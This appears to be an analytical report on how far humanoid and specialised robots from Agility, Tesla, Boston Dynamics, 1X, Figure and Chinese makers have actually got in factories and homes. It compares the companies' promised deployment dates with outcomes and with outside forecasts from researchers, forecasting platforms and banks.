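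Agility's accounts are a useful check because the company listed its shares in November and had to disclose its revenue. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was $174,362 and it sold no robots. In an illustrative model for investors, management assumed that one robot would bring in about $500,000 over five years, or $50,000 per half-year. At that rate, three or four robots would account for the company's revenue. Early customers may pay much less, so more robots may be at work, but the revenue suggests that customers are not yet paying full price for dozens of them.

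### Tesla's plants and Chinese factories

Tesla has released far less about the work its Optimus humanoid does. In January 2026 Musk told investors that Optimus was "not in usage in our factories in a material way" and that the robots were mainly there to learn, according to Humanoid.guide. Tesla has never published a production count, and the claims that more than a thousand Optimus robots work on its production lines do not come from the company.

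By October Tesla had begun early production in Fremont, California, but Lambert reports that the hands, durability and AI still needed work. Musk wants to be sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use. Tesla has no working fleet of humanoids to supply data, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 and have them practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. Collecting data this way would be expensive, and the plan confirms that Tesla does not consider its robots ready for ordinary work.

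Some Chinese companies have published more specific results. Xiaomi's nut-loading robots improved from 90.2 to 98 percent. Nexithon Technologies describes an eight-hour trial in which PIABOT's G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks without an error. The robot also cut the cycle time for a seat-belt component from 18 to 12.9 seconds. At that speed, 2,283 tasks take slightly over eight hours, so the robot must have worked almost continuously.

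If the count is right, this is among the best results for a general-purpose design in a factory. With 2,283 successes in a row, the failure rate is below about 0.13 percent, with 95 percent confidence. At the robot's speed, a rate that high would still mean three failures per shift. A seat-belt component also has the same shape every time, so the trial is evidence of reliability at one repeated motion, not of flexibility.

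Aitu, a Chinese maker of sewing systems, has robots in garment factories that separate pieces of fabric. According to People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), too much force distorts the cloth and too little fails to pick it up. Nexithon Technologies gives a success rate of 97 percent and an estimated payback time of 18 months. That success rate might be too low for a car line, but it can be acceptable here because a robot that misses a piece of cloth can usually try again.

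Shipments look much more impressive than these records. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the year to September, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. AgiBot had the largest share. Most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and public venues, where buyers may only want a robot that waves and talks.

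Alex Zhou, who founded the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, thinks that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025 but that only a few thousand were working. Helen Fang, an analyst at HSBC, estimates that about half of Chinese demand comes from factories. Both could be right, since a factory may buy a humanoid to collect training data or to try it out. Shipment figures therefore don't measure how many humanoids are working.

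The table lists the records of individual robots, with a dash where the company has not published a figure. The makers measured nearly all of the figures themselves. GXO has confirmed its tote count, and Schaeffler has confirmed the lower of the two robot numbers.

| Robot and site | Robots | Work reported | Success rate | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, Hyundai's training centre | – | – | – | – |
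| Figure 02, BMW | 2 | 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours | – | – |
| Digit, GXO | 3 | More than 100,000 totes | About 98% "while on-task" | – |
| Digit, Schaeffler | 3 or 8 | Daily eight-hour shifts | – | – |
| Optimus, Tesla | – | Mainly learning | – | – |
| G2, PIABOT's trial | – | 2,283 tasks in 8 hours | No errors | – |

The empty last column matters most for autonomy, since a robot can reach any of these totals with an attendant beside it all day.

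### What Spot and Stretch gain from doing less

Boston Dynamics' more specialised robots have better records. Two Spot robots began inspecting GlobalFoundries' plant in Singapore in April 2026, and by mid-November they had walked nearly 900 kilometres and made more than 90,000 inspections. That is roughly two kilometres and 200 inspections per robot per day. The robots work below the cleanroom, among the pumps and gas lines that supply the production machines. Boston Dynamics says they complete 99 percent of their missions successfully.

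Spot's success rate is only slightly higher than the rate Agility reports for Digit, but a missed reading is a much less serious failure than a dropped part, since Spot can usually take the reading on its next round. Spot also needs no fingers, and a small error in its position only shifts the picture.

Having a narrow task also made the business case simpler. When GlobalFoundries wanted to monitor the equipment at its Vermont plant, it considered installing thousands of fixed sensors. Boston Dynamics' *Automating Predictive Maintenance at semiconductor manufacturer GlobalFoundries* quotes Samantha Garrison, who helps run the plant's automation, as saying that putting sensors on every machine was uneconomical. One Spot robot could carry a set of sensors to all of them. Software at the plant can read gauges in Spot's pictures and detect equipment that is running hot.

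Stretch goes further in the same direction, with a wheeled base and a single arm that grips with suction cups, since nearly every box has a flat side. This avoids two of the hardest problems in humanoid design, keeping the robot balanced and making fingers that don't wear out. Stretch robots have unloaded 20 million boxes, about 200 times the number of totes Digit has moved at GXO. The fleets differ greatly in size, so these totals can't be used to compare speed, but they do show which design customers have been ready to use in large numbers. The logistics company DHL has ordered more than 1,000 additional Stretch robots, according to Boston Dynamics' *Media Coverage*.

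These robots cannot do anything outside their specialty. Spot can find an overheating motor at GlobalFoundries, but a person has to repair it. Hyundai's Georgia plant has over 300 robots in general assembly, where a typical plant might have 30, but it still employs 500 people there. Some of these workers supervise machines from a tablet, while others work seat belts into position or check that buttons snap into place (Hansen, 2026, *Robots are everywhere in Hyundai’s Georgia plant, but they can’t do everything*).

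That leftover work is the market for Atlas, and engineers have found it the hardest to automate. Jackowski likewise writes that if Hyundai hasn't automated something, there is a good reason for it. The good records of Spot and Stretch therefore suggest that Boston Dynamics can build and maintain a product, but they are weak evidence that Atlas will succeed at tasks that specialised machines could not do.

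### Robots in homes

The best-known humanoid for homes is NEO, a soft-bodied robot weighing about 30 kilograms. Its maker, 1X, opened orders in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month to rent. Merritt (2026) reports in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that NEO moves slowly and lasts about four hours on a charge.

When 1X launched NEO, people did most of the robot's work remotely. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* describes operators who wear Quest 3 headsets, see inside the home through the robot's cameras, and steer it through jobs such as loading a dishwasher. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, told *The Wall Street Journal* that buyers would have to accept this, because "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better," according to DroneXL (2025).

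Joanna Stern tested NEO for the newspaper and had it load a dishwasher and fetch a bottle of water from a nearby fridge. Fetching the water took more than a minute, with a person steering the robot throughout. Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot* describes the test as slow and error-prone, with no autonomous actions. This was a thorough look at the robot by an outsider, but it took place before any deliveries and shows only how NEO performed at the start.

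NEO has better hands now, but Vargas (2026) concludes in *Home robots can already walk* that it still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. In October the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра described the robot as working under an operator in a headset. It is unclear how much NEO now does alone, and at which chores.

Teleoperation makes the robot useful sooner and supplies training data, but it saves no labour because a remote operator does the work. If 1X paid an operator $20 an hour, a monthly rent of $499 would cover 25 hours, or about 50 minutes a day, with nothing left to pay for the robot. The company could accept that loss for a while to collect data. To make money from customers who want several hours of housework a day, it needs NEO to do most of that work autonomously.

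Figure has measured autonomy in homes more directly. On 17 September 2026 it reported testing its Helix 2.5 model on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that were new to the robot. The humanoids completed 56 percent of the trials, according to Salvador (2026) in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A model trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed 9 percent.

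Figure counted a trial as successful only if the robot finished the whole task, a stricter standard than the partial credit in the π0.5 study. It also tested in 30 homes, ten times as many as that study used. The large gap between the two models is strong evidence that human data helps a robot work in unfamiliar places. Still, a robot that succeeds 56 percent of the time would complete three chores in a row only about 18 percent of the time. Figure also ran the test itself and chose chores in which mistakes, such as a badly folded towel, do much less harm than a broken glass or a pan left on a hot stove.

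NEO's competitors are mostly further behind. The New York startup Tuesday Labs, led by a former Boston Dynamics employee, is taking deposits for Voxel, a two-legged robot meant to tidy rooms, fetch things and water plants. Its grippers only open and close, and its hardware still needs a major redesign, *Media Monitor* reports.

None of these robots does varied tasks in an unstructured setting with little supervision. Spot and Stretch need relatively little help because their jobs are narrow. NEO can attempt some of the most varied work in some of the least orderly places because a person is available to steer it. The table's placements on these three scales of autonomy are approximate, especially where a company has not published how often people intervene.

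| Robot | Variety of tasks | Setting | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch | Unloading boxes | Warehouses and trucks | Software, with staff nearby |
| Spot at GlobalFoundries | A few kinds of inspection | A working plant along known routes | Software, with a person to call on |
| Figure 02 at BMW | Loading three metal parts | One station on a production line | Software, with an unknown number of interventions |
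| Digit at GXO | Moving totes | One warehouse | Software, with an unknown amount of help |
| Atlas in Georgia | Several jobs with car parts | A copy of a production site | Researchers beside the robot |
| Figure's home trials | Three kinds of chore | 30 unfamiliar homes | A policy under test by its maker |
| NEO | Many household chores | Customers' homes | Often a remote operator |

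## Dates promised, dates missed and outside forecasts

No humanoid at work in late 2026 does varied jobs with little supervision, but several companies have given dates by which large numbers of their humanoids will be useful. Many of these dates are hard to check because words like "deployed" can mean very different things.

### Built, shipped, working and unsupervised

A company can promise four things about a robot, each harder to achieve than the one before. The robot can be **built**, meaning that it has left the production line. It can be **shipped** to a customer, who may belong to the same corporate group. It can do **paid work**, meaning a job that the customer would otherwise pay a person or another machine to do. Or it can work **unsupervised** for whole shifts. A company can build and ship many robots that do little paid or unsupervised work. A promise about factory capacity is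 weaker than all four, because capacity is only the number of robots a plant could build.

News reports often confuse Hyundai's plans to build Atlas robots with its plans to deploy them, or misstate where the robots will go. In January 2026, Axios reported that Hyundai planned to manufacture 30,000 Atlas robots a year by 2028 and to deploy them gradually, starting at one plant. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) described the same plan as deploying 30,000 robots a year from 2028. In May, the headline of Hoodline's *Robot Army Headed For Hyundai* (2026) put 25,000 Atlas "workers" at the Georgia plant, although the article describes them as spread across factories in several countries. Hyundai has promised to create 8,100 jobs for people at that plant, so the headline would mean about three robots for every person.

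### Hyundai's and Boston Dynamics' dates

Boston Dynamics' best precedent for mass production is Spot. In 2018 Marc Raibert, then the company's chief executive, expected to be building about 1,000 of the robots a year by mid-2019. General sales began only in 2020, and the total number of Spots with customers did not pass 1,000 until about 2023. The robot proved useful, but demand and production grew much more slowly than Raibert had expected.

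Robert Playter, Raibert's successor, was vaguer about Atlas. When the company unveiled the electric version in April 2024, Playter expected pilot tests at Hyundai in early 2025 and full production a few years later. The factory test that CBS filmed took place in October 2025. If that was the first test, the pilot started at least half a year late.

The next large promise came in April 2025, when Boston Dynamics (2025) announced that Hyundai Motor Group would buy "tens of thousands of robots in the next few years". That total included Spot and Stretch as well as Atlas, and the announcement gave no date for Atlas in Hyundai's factories beyond "in the future". Playter said Hyundai would become the company's biggest customer. Purchases by Boston Dynamics' owner are weaker evidence of demand than purchases by outside customers, because Hyundai gains from the company's growth even if the robots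 don't pay for themselves at first.

In December 2025, The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor Group to unveil AI robotics strategy at CES* (2025) reported that Atlas would begin test operations at the Georgia plant in 2026, autonomously sorting and moving parts. In January 2026, Hyundai Motor Group set 2028 as the date for parts sequencing there. The table lists the main promises and their status in early December 2026.

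| Made in | Promise | Kind | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 1,000 Spots a year by mid-2019 | Built | Missed |
| April 2024 | Atlas pilot tests at Hyundai from early 2025 | Trial | Test filmed in October 2025 |
| April 2025 | Tens of thousands of robots for Hyundai in "the next few years" | Shipped | Too vague to miss yet |
| December 2025 | Atlas test operations at the Georgia plant in 2026 | Trial | Training in a mock factory on the site |
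| January 2026 | Parts sequencing in Georgia by 2028 | Work | Not due, date unchanged |
| January 2026 | Assembly of components by 2030 | Work | Not due, date unchanged |
| January 2026 | 30,000 Atlas robots a year by 2028 | Capacity | Not due, some statements give 2030 |
| May 2026 | More than 25,000 Atlas robots in Hyundai and Kia plants | Shipped | No completion date |
| May 2026 | Atlas at Kia's Georgia plant in the second half of 2029 | Work | Not due |

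None of these promises mentions unsupervised work, and none gives a date for homes.

The dates for sequencing and assembly have been stable. At the end of October, 권 (2026), in *공급망 구축부터 고난도 작업까지···2030 아틀라스 청사진 나왔다*, described a roadmap that still had Atlas starting work in the US in 2028 and doing precision assembly in 2030. Hyundai aims to have the main components ready for mass production in 2027. Ten months without a delay is only mildly encouraging, because dates this far away rarely move before anyone has to meet them. Hyundai has kept one closer date. Its May investor slides, presented by Hyundai Mobis, promised the training centre for summer 2026, and it started pilot operations in June.

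#### When will Hyundai build 30,000 a year?

The target date for producing 30,000 Atlas robots a year is less consistent. *Partner View / Hyundai’s Euisun Chung on scaling American investment* (Smith, 2026), an April interview in a series featuring the news company's business partners, quotes Chung on "producing up to 30,000 Atlas units per year by 2030". In May, The Investor again reported a target of 2028. In September, *보스턴다이나믹스 IPO 속도 조절…현대차, 아틀라스 ‘3만대 양산’ 먼저* (송, 2026) gave 2030. These statements can all be true if Hyundai finishes a factory with that capacity in 2028 and reaches full production by 2030. But 30,000 finished robots should probably be expected in 2030 rather than 2028.

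The Korean Car Blog's *Hyundai vs. Tesla* (2026) repeats an even larger projection from a Korean press report, of 35,000 to 40,000 robots in 2028 and 150,000 a year in 2029, and describes it as an official signal. Hyundai's own presentations contain nothing close to 150,000 a year.

The plans for components also suggest a slower start. Hyundai Mobis is to run an American factory for actuators, which make up about 60 percent of a humanoid's material costs, according to The Investor. Hoodline reports a planned output of roughly 350,000 actuators a year, which is probably too few for Hyundai's mass-production goals, although Hoodline considers it enough. Atlas has 56 degrees of freedom, and if each needs its own actuator, 350,000 would be enough for 6,250 robots. If another supplier made half of the actuators, the factory would support 12,500 robots a year. To reach 30,000, Hyundai would have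 to expand the factory or buy more actuators elsewhere.

Money is another constraint. Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group to Deploy 25,000 "Robot Employees" at Auto Plants* reports an initial production cost of $140,000 per robot. At that price, 25,000 robots would cost $3.5 billion. The group's 16 manufacturing sites would average more than 1,500 robots each, and so far only two sites have a starting date. Hyundai wants to fill its own plants before selling Atlas widely, which removes the risk of finding no buyers but means Hyundai bears the cost if the robots fall short of expectations.

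#### What the executives said about readiness

After the factory test, several outlets reported that full-time work for Atlas was still years away. eWeek and The Drive's *Your next Hyundai may be built by a humanoid robot in Georgia* attribute the remark to Hyundai, but MotorBiscuit attributes it to Playter. The Drive's version is the most cautious, with "years" before even one Atlas works full-time on the assembly line. Heung-soo Kim, Hyundai's head of global strategy, said at about the same time that development was "on track", which is consistent with these reports if the plan had always allowed several years.

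In a January 2026 interview, Playter gave conditions for the 2028 deployment, according to Briefly's *Boston Dynamics CEO says his humanoid robots will need to learn*. He said a useful factory robot would have to do about a hundred different tasks, learn a new one in a day or two, and be 99.9 percent reliable. He added that the AI was "not quite there yet".

The learning speed is less demanding than it sounds. At two days per task, one team could teach a hundred tasks in 200 working days, less than a year. The reliability is much harder to achieve. If Playter meant the success rate of whole jobs, 99.9 percent would mean about two failures in a five-shift week on a line with a 76-second cycle. If he meant the share of time that the hardware is running, we can infer almost nothing about the policy from the figure. Boston Dynamics has published neither number for Atlas.

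### Losses, a stock listing and the union

Boston Dynamics lost 528.4 billion won in 2025, or about $390 million, according to KSL's *Exclusive-IPO for humanoid robot maker Boston Dynamics unlikely in 2027, executive says* (2026), a Reuters report. 송 puts the losses from 2021 to 2025 at 1.76 trillion won, so 2025 accounts for 30 percent of the total. The company is spending faster as it approaches mass production, which is normal for a manufacturer but makes it depend on Hyundai's willingness to keep funding it.

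Investors had hoped a stock-market listing of Boston Dynamics would share the financial burden. In September 2026 an unnamed senior Hyundai executive told Reuters that a listing in 2027 "won't be easy". Hyundai says it never set a date. Joon-sung Kim, an analyst at Meritz Securities, thinks 2029 or 2030 is more likely because Hyundai first has to collect operating data and improve the robots.

It is unclear whether this makes the 2028 date more or less likely to hold. Without an approaching listing, Boston Dynamics has less reason to rush robots into a plant for show. But robot news still affects Hyundai Motor's share price, which more than doubled in early 2026 after the company unveiled the product version of Atlas, then lost much of the gain as updates on the robots became scarce. By mid-September the shares were up 25 percent for the year, while the broader market was up 60 percent. Executives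 can therefore benefit from announcing an ambitious date long before anyone can check whether it was met.

Opposition from workers could delay the larger plan for 25,000 robots. Hyundai's main unions in South Korea have warned that they will resist any humanoid that a labour agreement does not cover, and they want retraining and protection for existing staff, Hoodline reports. Carscoops' *Hyundai Now Fully Owns The Robot Maker* (2026) links a strike by Hyundai workers to the robots. The unions have the most power in Korean plants, so they are unlikely to stop a small start in Georgia in 2028. But if Hyundai cannot use Atlas in its Korean factories, it will need to place more of the 25,000 robots in other countries or sell them to outside customers sooner than planned.

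### Tesla, Figure and 1X

Tesla has a longer record of dates for humanoids than Hyundai, and Musk has set most of them.

| Made in | Promise | Kind | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype in 2022 | Built | Kept |
| July 2024 | Useful robots inside Tesla in 2025 | Work | Missed |
| July 2024 | High production for other companies, "hopefully", in 2026 | Shipped | Now about the end of 2027 |
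| January 2025 | 10,000 robots in 2025 | Built | No production count published |
| Before 2026 | Version 3 unveiled in the first quarter of 2026 | Shown | Delayed to the summer, then again |
| December 2026 | Useful robots at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 | Built | Not due |

*Optimus量产延期，进厂干活的时间表又要推迟了？* (尝鲜派, 2026) reports that a year after predicting 10,000 robots for 2025, Musk acknowledged that none was doing useful work in Tesla's factories. This doesn't show how many robots Tesla built. The article also reports that at the annual meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said mass production of version 3 was eight months behind the earlier plan.

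胡 (2026) writes in *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* that Tesla reported its first production-quality robots in October, from a line in Fremont designed for a million a year, and is preparing a second line in Texas with a long-term capacity of 10 million. But 易 (2026) notes in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that Tesla published no figures for output, orders or sales. The robot has about 10,000 parts, and the slowest supplier limits how fast Tesla can build it. Musk expects the line to need at least another year to reach 20,000 robots a week and warned investors not to expect large sales in 2027.

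凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026) reports that the first outside customers should get robots around the end of 2027 for dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial work. Homes are to follow as output grows, but Tesla gave no date for them. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) rightly stresses that nearly everything Musk announced there was a target. The October and December dates agree, so this forecast has not changed in its first six weeks.

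Musk has strong reasons to be optimistic in public. He estimates that humanoids could eventually bring in 80 percent of Tesla's revenue, and his pay plan, which shareholders approved in 2025, includes a milestone of one million robots delivered. But in October he told investors how much of the robot still needed work. That admission is more credible than his forecasts because it could have lowered the share price rather than raised it.

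On 21 October, Musk promised to release a video within one or two months of Optimus doing things that nobody has programmed in advance. Tesla also wants to put its AI5 chip in the robot around April 2027, but it does not expect to mass-produce the chip until the second quarter, which leaves little room for delay.

Figure and 1X have given earlier dates for putting robots in homes than either carmaker. In February 2025 Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, announced that early tests in homes would take place that year. The results of Figure's trial in unfamiliar homes came in September 2026. Adcock had promised a test rather than a product, so keeping the promise did not depend on the test going well. Figure has also spoken of building 100,000 robots over four years from early 2025, a period that ends in 2029.

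1X's Børnich said in March 2025 that NEO would enter at least a few hundred homes by the end of the year. But 1X only opened public orders that October, with the first American deliveries planned for 2026. Unlike Hyundai, 1X can meet shipping dates by having remote operators do what the robot's control policy can't. Putting a thousand NEOs in homes would therefore be a manufacturing achievement, but it would not show how much housework the robots do by themselves.

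### Brooks's dated predictions

Rodney Brooks has published one of the longest-running sets of dated predictions about robots. On 1 January 2018 he predicted when events in robotics, self-driving and space travel would happen, and promised to grade himself every New Year's Day until 2050. Most of the predictions are that an event will happen either by a certain year or no earlier than a certain year.

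| Brooks's prediction of 2018 | Date |
|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | No earlier than 2030, by 2040 |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home, laboratory demonstration | No earlier than 2026 |
| The same robot as an expensive product | No earlier than 2030 |
| The same robot as an affordable product | No earlier than 2035 |
| A robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | No earlier than 2028 |

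Brooks's method is one experienced person's judgement. Its strength is that he cannot quietly change a date, and he has conceded in several scorecards that some of his predictions were too optimistic. In the January 2026 scorecard he added new predictions for the next ten years. He expects deployed robots to remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036, and walking humanoids to remain too dangerous for people to be near unless engineers find new mechanical designs.

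A prediction that something will happen "no earlier than 2030" can only fail if it happens sooner. If home robots arrive in 2060, Brooks will still have been right, so a good score on such entries shows that he was cautious enough, not that he knew when the robots would come. The entry on hands is more informative because it sets both an earliest and a latest date. It would fail if dexterous hands became generally available in 2028 or if they still weren't by 2040.

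Brooks's first prediction about homes will soon be hard to grade. Figure's 2026 trial in 30 homes involved only three kinds of chore, and Figure did not claim in its announcement that the robots could cope with every staircase and cluttered hallway. A supporter of humanoids could argue that the trial counts as the laboratory demonstration Brooks predicted, and that it came in the earliest year he allowed. Brooks might reply that a trial in 30 homes does not show that the robots can handle "almost any" home.

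Besides having a business interest in wheeled robots, Brooks gains when his public claims about hype prove right. He publishes both his forecasts and his interests, so readers can at least compare them easily.

### Other researchers and forecasting platforms

Sergey Levine, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, is much more optimistic. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his median estimate for a robot that could run a household autonomously was 2030, meaning even odds of an earlier or later date. He argued that robots only need to become good enough to do some real jobs, after which the data from those jobs will improve them. Physical Intelligence makes the control policies that such robots would need, so it benefits if investors agree with him.

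Ken Goldberg, whose parcel-sorting company also has a stake in the question, expects progress to be slow without conventional engineering. All three researchers therefore have a commercial interest, and each one's forecast favours their own kind of robot or software. This doesn't prove bias, since people also found companies around what they already believe, but it would be a mistake to treat the three opinions as independent.

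WBUR's report from the January show, *Hyundai and Boston Dynamics unveil humanoid robot Atlas at CES* (2026), noted that many experts expected a long wait before humanoids that can do many different tasks become established in workplaces or homes. It did not name those experts or specify how long the wait would be. The report also cited Alex Panas of the consultancy McKinsey, who doubted that the successful machines would all look human.

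Forecasting platforms reduce vagueness by defining in advance what would count as success. Metaculus, which combines probabilities submitted by volunteers, has a well-known question about when the first general AI system will arrive. One condition is that the system can assemble a "circa-2021 Ferrari 312 T4 1:8 scale automobile model" from instructions. During 2025 the median answer was in the early 2030s.

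Assembling a model car is a good test of dexterity, planning and persistence, but the forecast is a poor guide to when robots will be ready for factories. The same system must also pass a two-hour Turing test and do well on knowledge and programming tests, so the forecast date is for whichever of the four conditions is met last. One successful assembly also doesn't show how reliably a robot would build the next thousand cars. For Atlas, a more useful question would be whether 100 robots in Georgia will average less than one intervention per shift over a full month by the end of 2028, though forecasters would have little evidence without published intervention counts.

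Expert forecasts of what machines will be able to do can shift by decades with the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked some when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every *occupation*. Both questions cover physical work. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is just a collection of tasks. A year earlier, the forecast for tasks had been 2060. Differences this large suggest that experts' dates for general-purpose robots need very wide margins of error.

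### What banks expect

Banks mostly forecast sales rather than autonomy. In an April 2025 announcement, Boston Dynamics quoted a Goldman Sachs projection of more than $38 billion in humanoid sales by 2035. In early 2024, the bank had raised that projection from $6 billion, citing faster progress in AI and cheaper components. It also raised its forecast of units shipped in 2035 to 1.4 million.

Dividing the forecast market value by the number of robots gives an average price of about $27,000 each. The first production Atlas costs about five times as much to make. Either its cost will have to fall a great deal, or most of those 1.4 million robots will be much simpler machines, perhaps the kind that now greet visitors in shops. Either way, the forecast doesn't show when a robot will be able to sort parts in a car factory.

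In 2025 Morgan Stanley projected a humanoid market of $5 trillion a year by 2050, with a billion robots in use. It also expected adoption to stay fairly slow until the mid-2030s, so even one of the most optimistic banks expects most of the growth to come after all of Hyundai's dates. The analysts are also very unlikely to be held accountable for a projection that can't be checked until 2050.

Korean brokers have tried to value Boston Dynamics itself, and their results are far apart.

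| Source | Estimated value, in trillion won | Refers to |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank's sale of its shares | About 5 | July 2026 |
| Market estimates cited by Samsung Securities | 50 to 100 | 2026 |
| IBK Securities | 141 | 2030 |
| KB Securities | 128 | 2035 |

The first row scales up the estimated 500 billion won for SoftBank's 9.65 percent stake to value the whole company. An option contract may set a price well below what buyers would pay in a free market, so this figure is not a fair valuation. Still, a gap of 10 to 28 times is large, and the brokers' figures depend on sales that have not begun.

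According to 송, the IBK estimate assumes Boston Dynamics will sell 65,000 Atlas, Stretch and Spot robots in 2030 for nearly 10.9 trillion won, or about $124,000 each. If Hyundai builds at most 30,000 Atlas robots that year, at least 35,000 of the robots sold must be Spots and Stretches. DHL's order for more than 1,000 Stretch robots was large by Boston Dynamics' standards, so the estimate would also require much higher demand for the company's existing products.

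Hyun-su Kim, a fund manager at IBK Asset Management, part of the same banking group, was more sceptical. He told Reuters that replacing workers on the assembly line "might take far more time", and that dancing robots were not difficult to make but robots that carry heavy loads and do manufacturing work were. Different incentives may partly explain the disagreement. Brokers earn fees when clients trade shares and companies list them, so they have some reason to publish optimistic valuations, while a fund manager who overpays loses clients' money. The two statements are also about different things.

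### Does past slippage justify a discount?

One way to use the record is to compare how long each promise took with how long it was supposed to take. Call the ratio the stretch:

stretch = actual time ÷ promised time

In July 2024, Musk hoped Tesla would supply robots to other companies in 2026, which was at most 29 months away. The latest date is the end of 2027, which would make the wait 41 months, or 1.4 times as long, if Tesla has no further delay. Playter's pilot took about 18 months instead of 11, or 1.6 times as long. Boston Dynamics took about five years to reach a total of 1,000 Spot robots, although Raibert had expected it to be building 1,000 a year after one year.

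If Hyundai's plans took 1.5 times as long as promised, counting from January 2026, sequencing would move from the middle of 2028 to about late 2029, and assembly from the end of 2030 to about the middle of 2033.

| Atlas's job | Promised | With a stretch of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts sequencing | Mid-2028 | Autumn 2029 |
| Assembling components | End of 2030 | Mid-2033 |

This correction is rough because it rests on a few promises that people remember partly because they went wrong. Tesla's first prototype and Hyundai's training centre were both on time. The pattern is still plausible, since companies kept promises to show or open something but were late on those that required robots to be useful or numerous.

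The argument against discounting promised dates is that robots in 2027 will run on much better AI than the robots in earlier promises. Xiaomi's nut-loading robots and Generalist AI's models have both become much more reliable in a short time. If policies keep improving like this, dates that assumed the progress of 2023 could turn out too cautious. Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress before, as the 13-year jump in Grace's survey suggests.

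Whether faster AI brings a date forward depends on what would otherwise have caused the delay. A robot is ready for a job only when its policy, hardware, supply of parts and permission to operate are all ready, so

ready date = the latest of (policy, hardware, supply, permission)

If the policy were ready in early 2028, durable hands in 2029, and everything else sooner, the robot would be ready a year earlier if the hands were finished a year earlier, but no earlier if only the policy were. The problems Musk listed in October included gears, wear and the hand as well as AI, and Lambert notes that Boston Dynamics and the Chinese company XPeng face the same hurdles. AI may help engineers design better hands, but they still have to run the hands for months to find out whether they last.

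The two arguments lead to different expectations for the next two years.

| Year | If past slippage is a good guide | If fast AI progress is a good guide |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Tesla moves outside deliveries into 2028. Atlas stays in training and short trials, with staff beside it | Tesla delivers to its first customers around December. Atlas learns most new sequencing jobs in a day or two |
| 2028 | At most a few dozen Atlas robots work at one plant, with frequent help. The new factory runs far below capacity | Hundreds of Atlas robots do sequencing, with one attendant for many of them. Assembly trials start ahead of schedule |

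For parts sequencing, the second column should get more weight than the record alone suggests. Hyundai controls the plant, can keep people out of the robots' area, and doesn't need a Korean union's consent to start in Georgia. The robot exists and can lift the parts, so the main obstacle is probably the policy's reliability, the area where AI has improved fastest. For producing 30,000 robots a year, the first column is the better guide, because better software does not produce more actuators or make hands last longer.

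Hyundai may also be able to meet the 2028 date with a limited deployment. It has promised to deploy Atlas for sequencing but has not said how many robots it will use, for how many hours or with how much help. Five robots filling one rack, each with an engineer nearby, would arguably be enough. The Drive reported that it would be "years" before one robot works the line full-time. That is a harder standard, and Hyundai could fail to meet it in 2028 but still announce that Atlas had started work on schedule.
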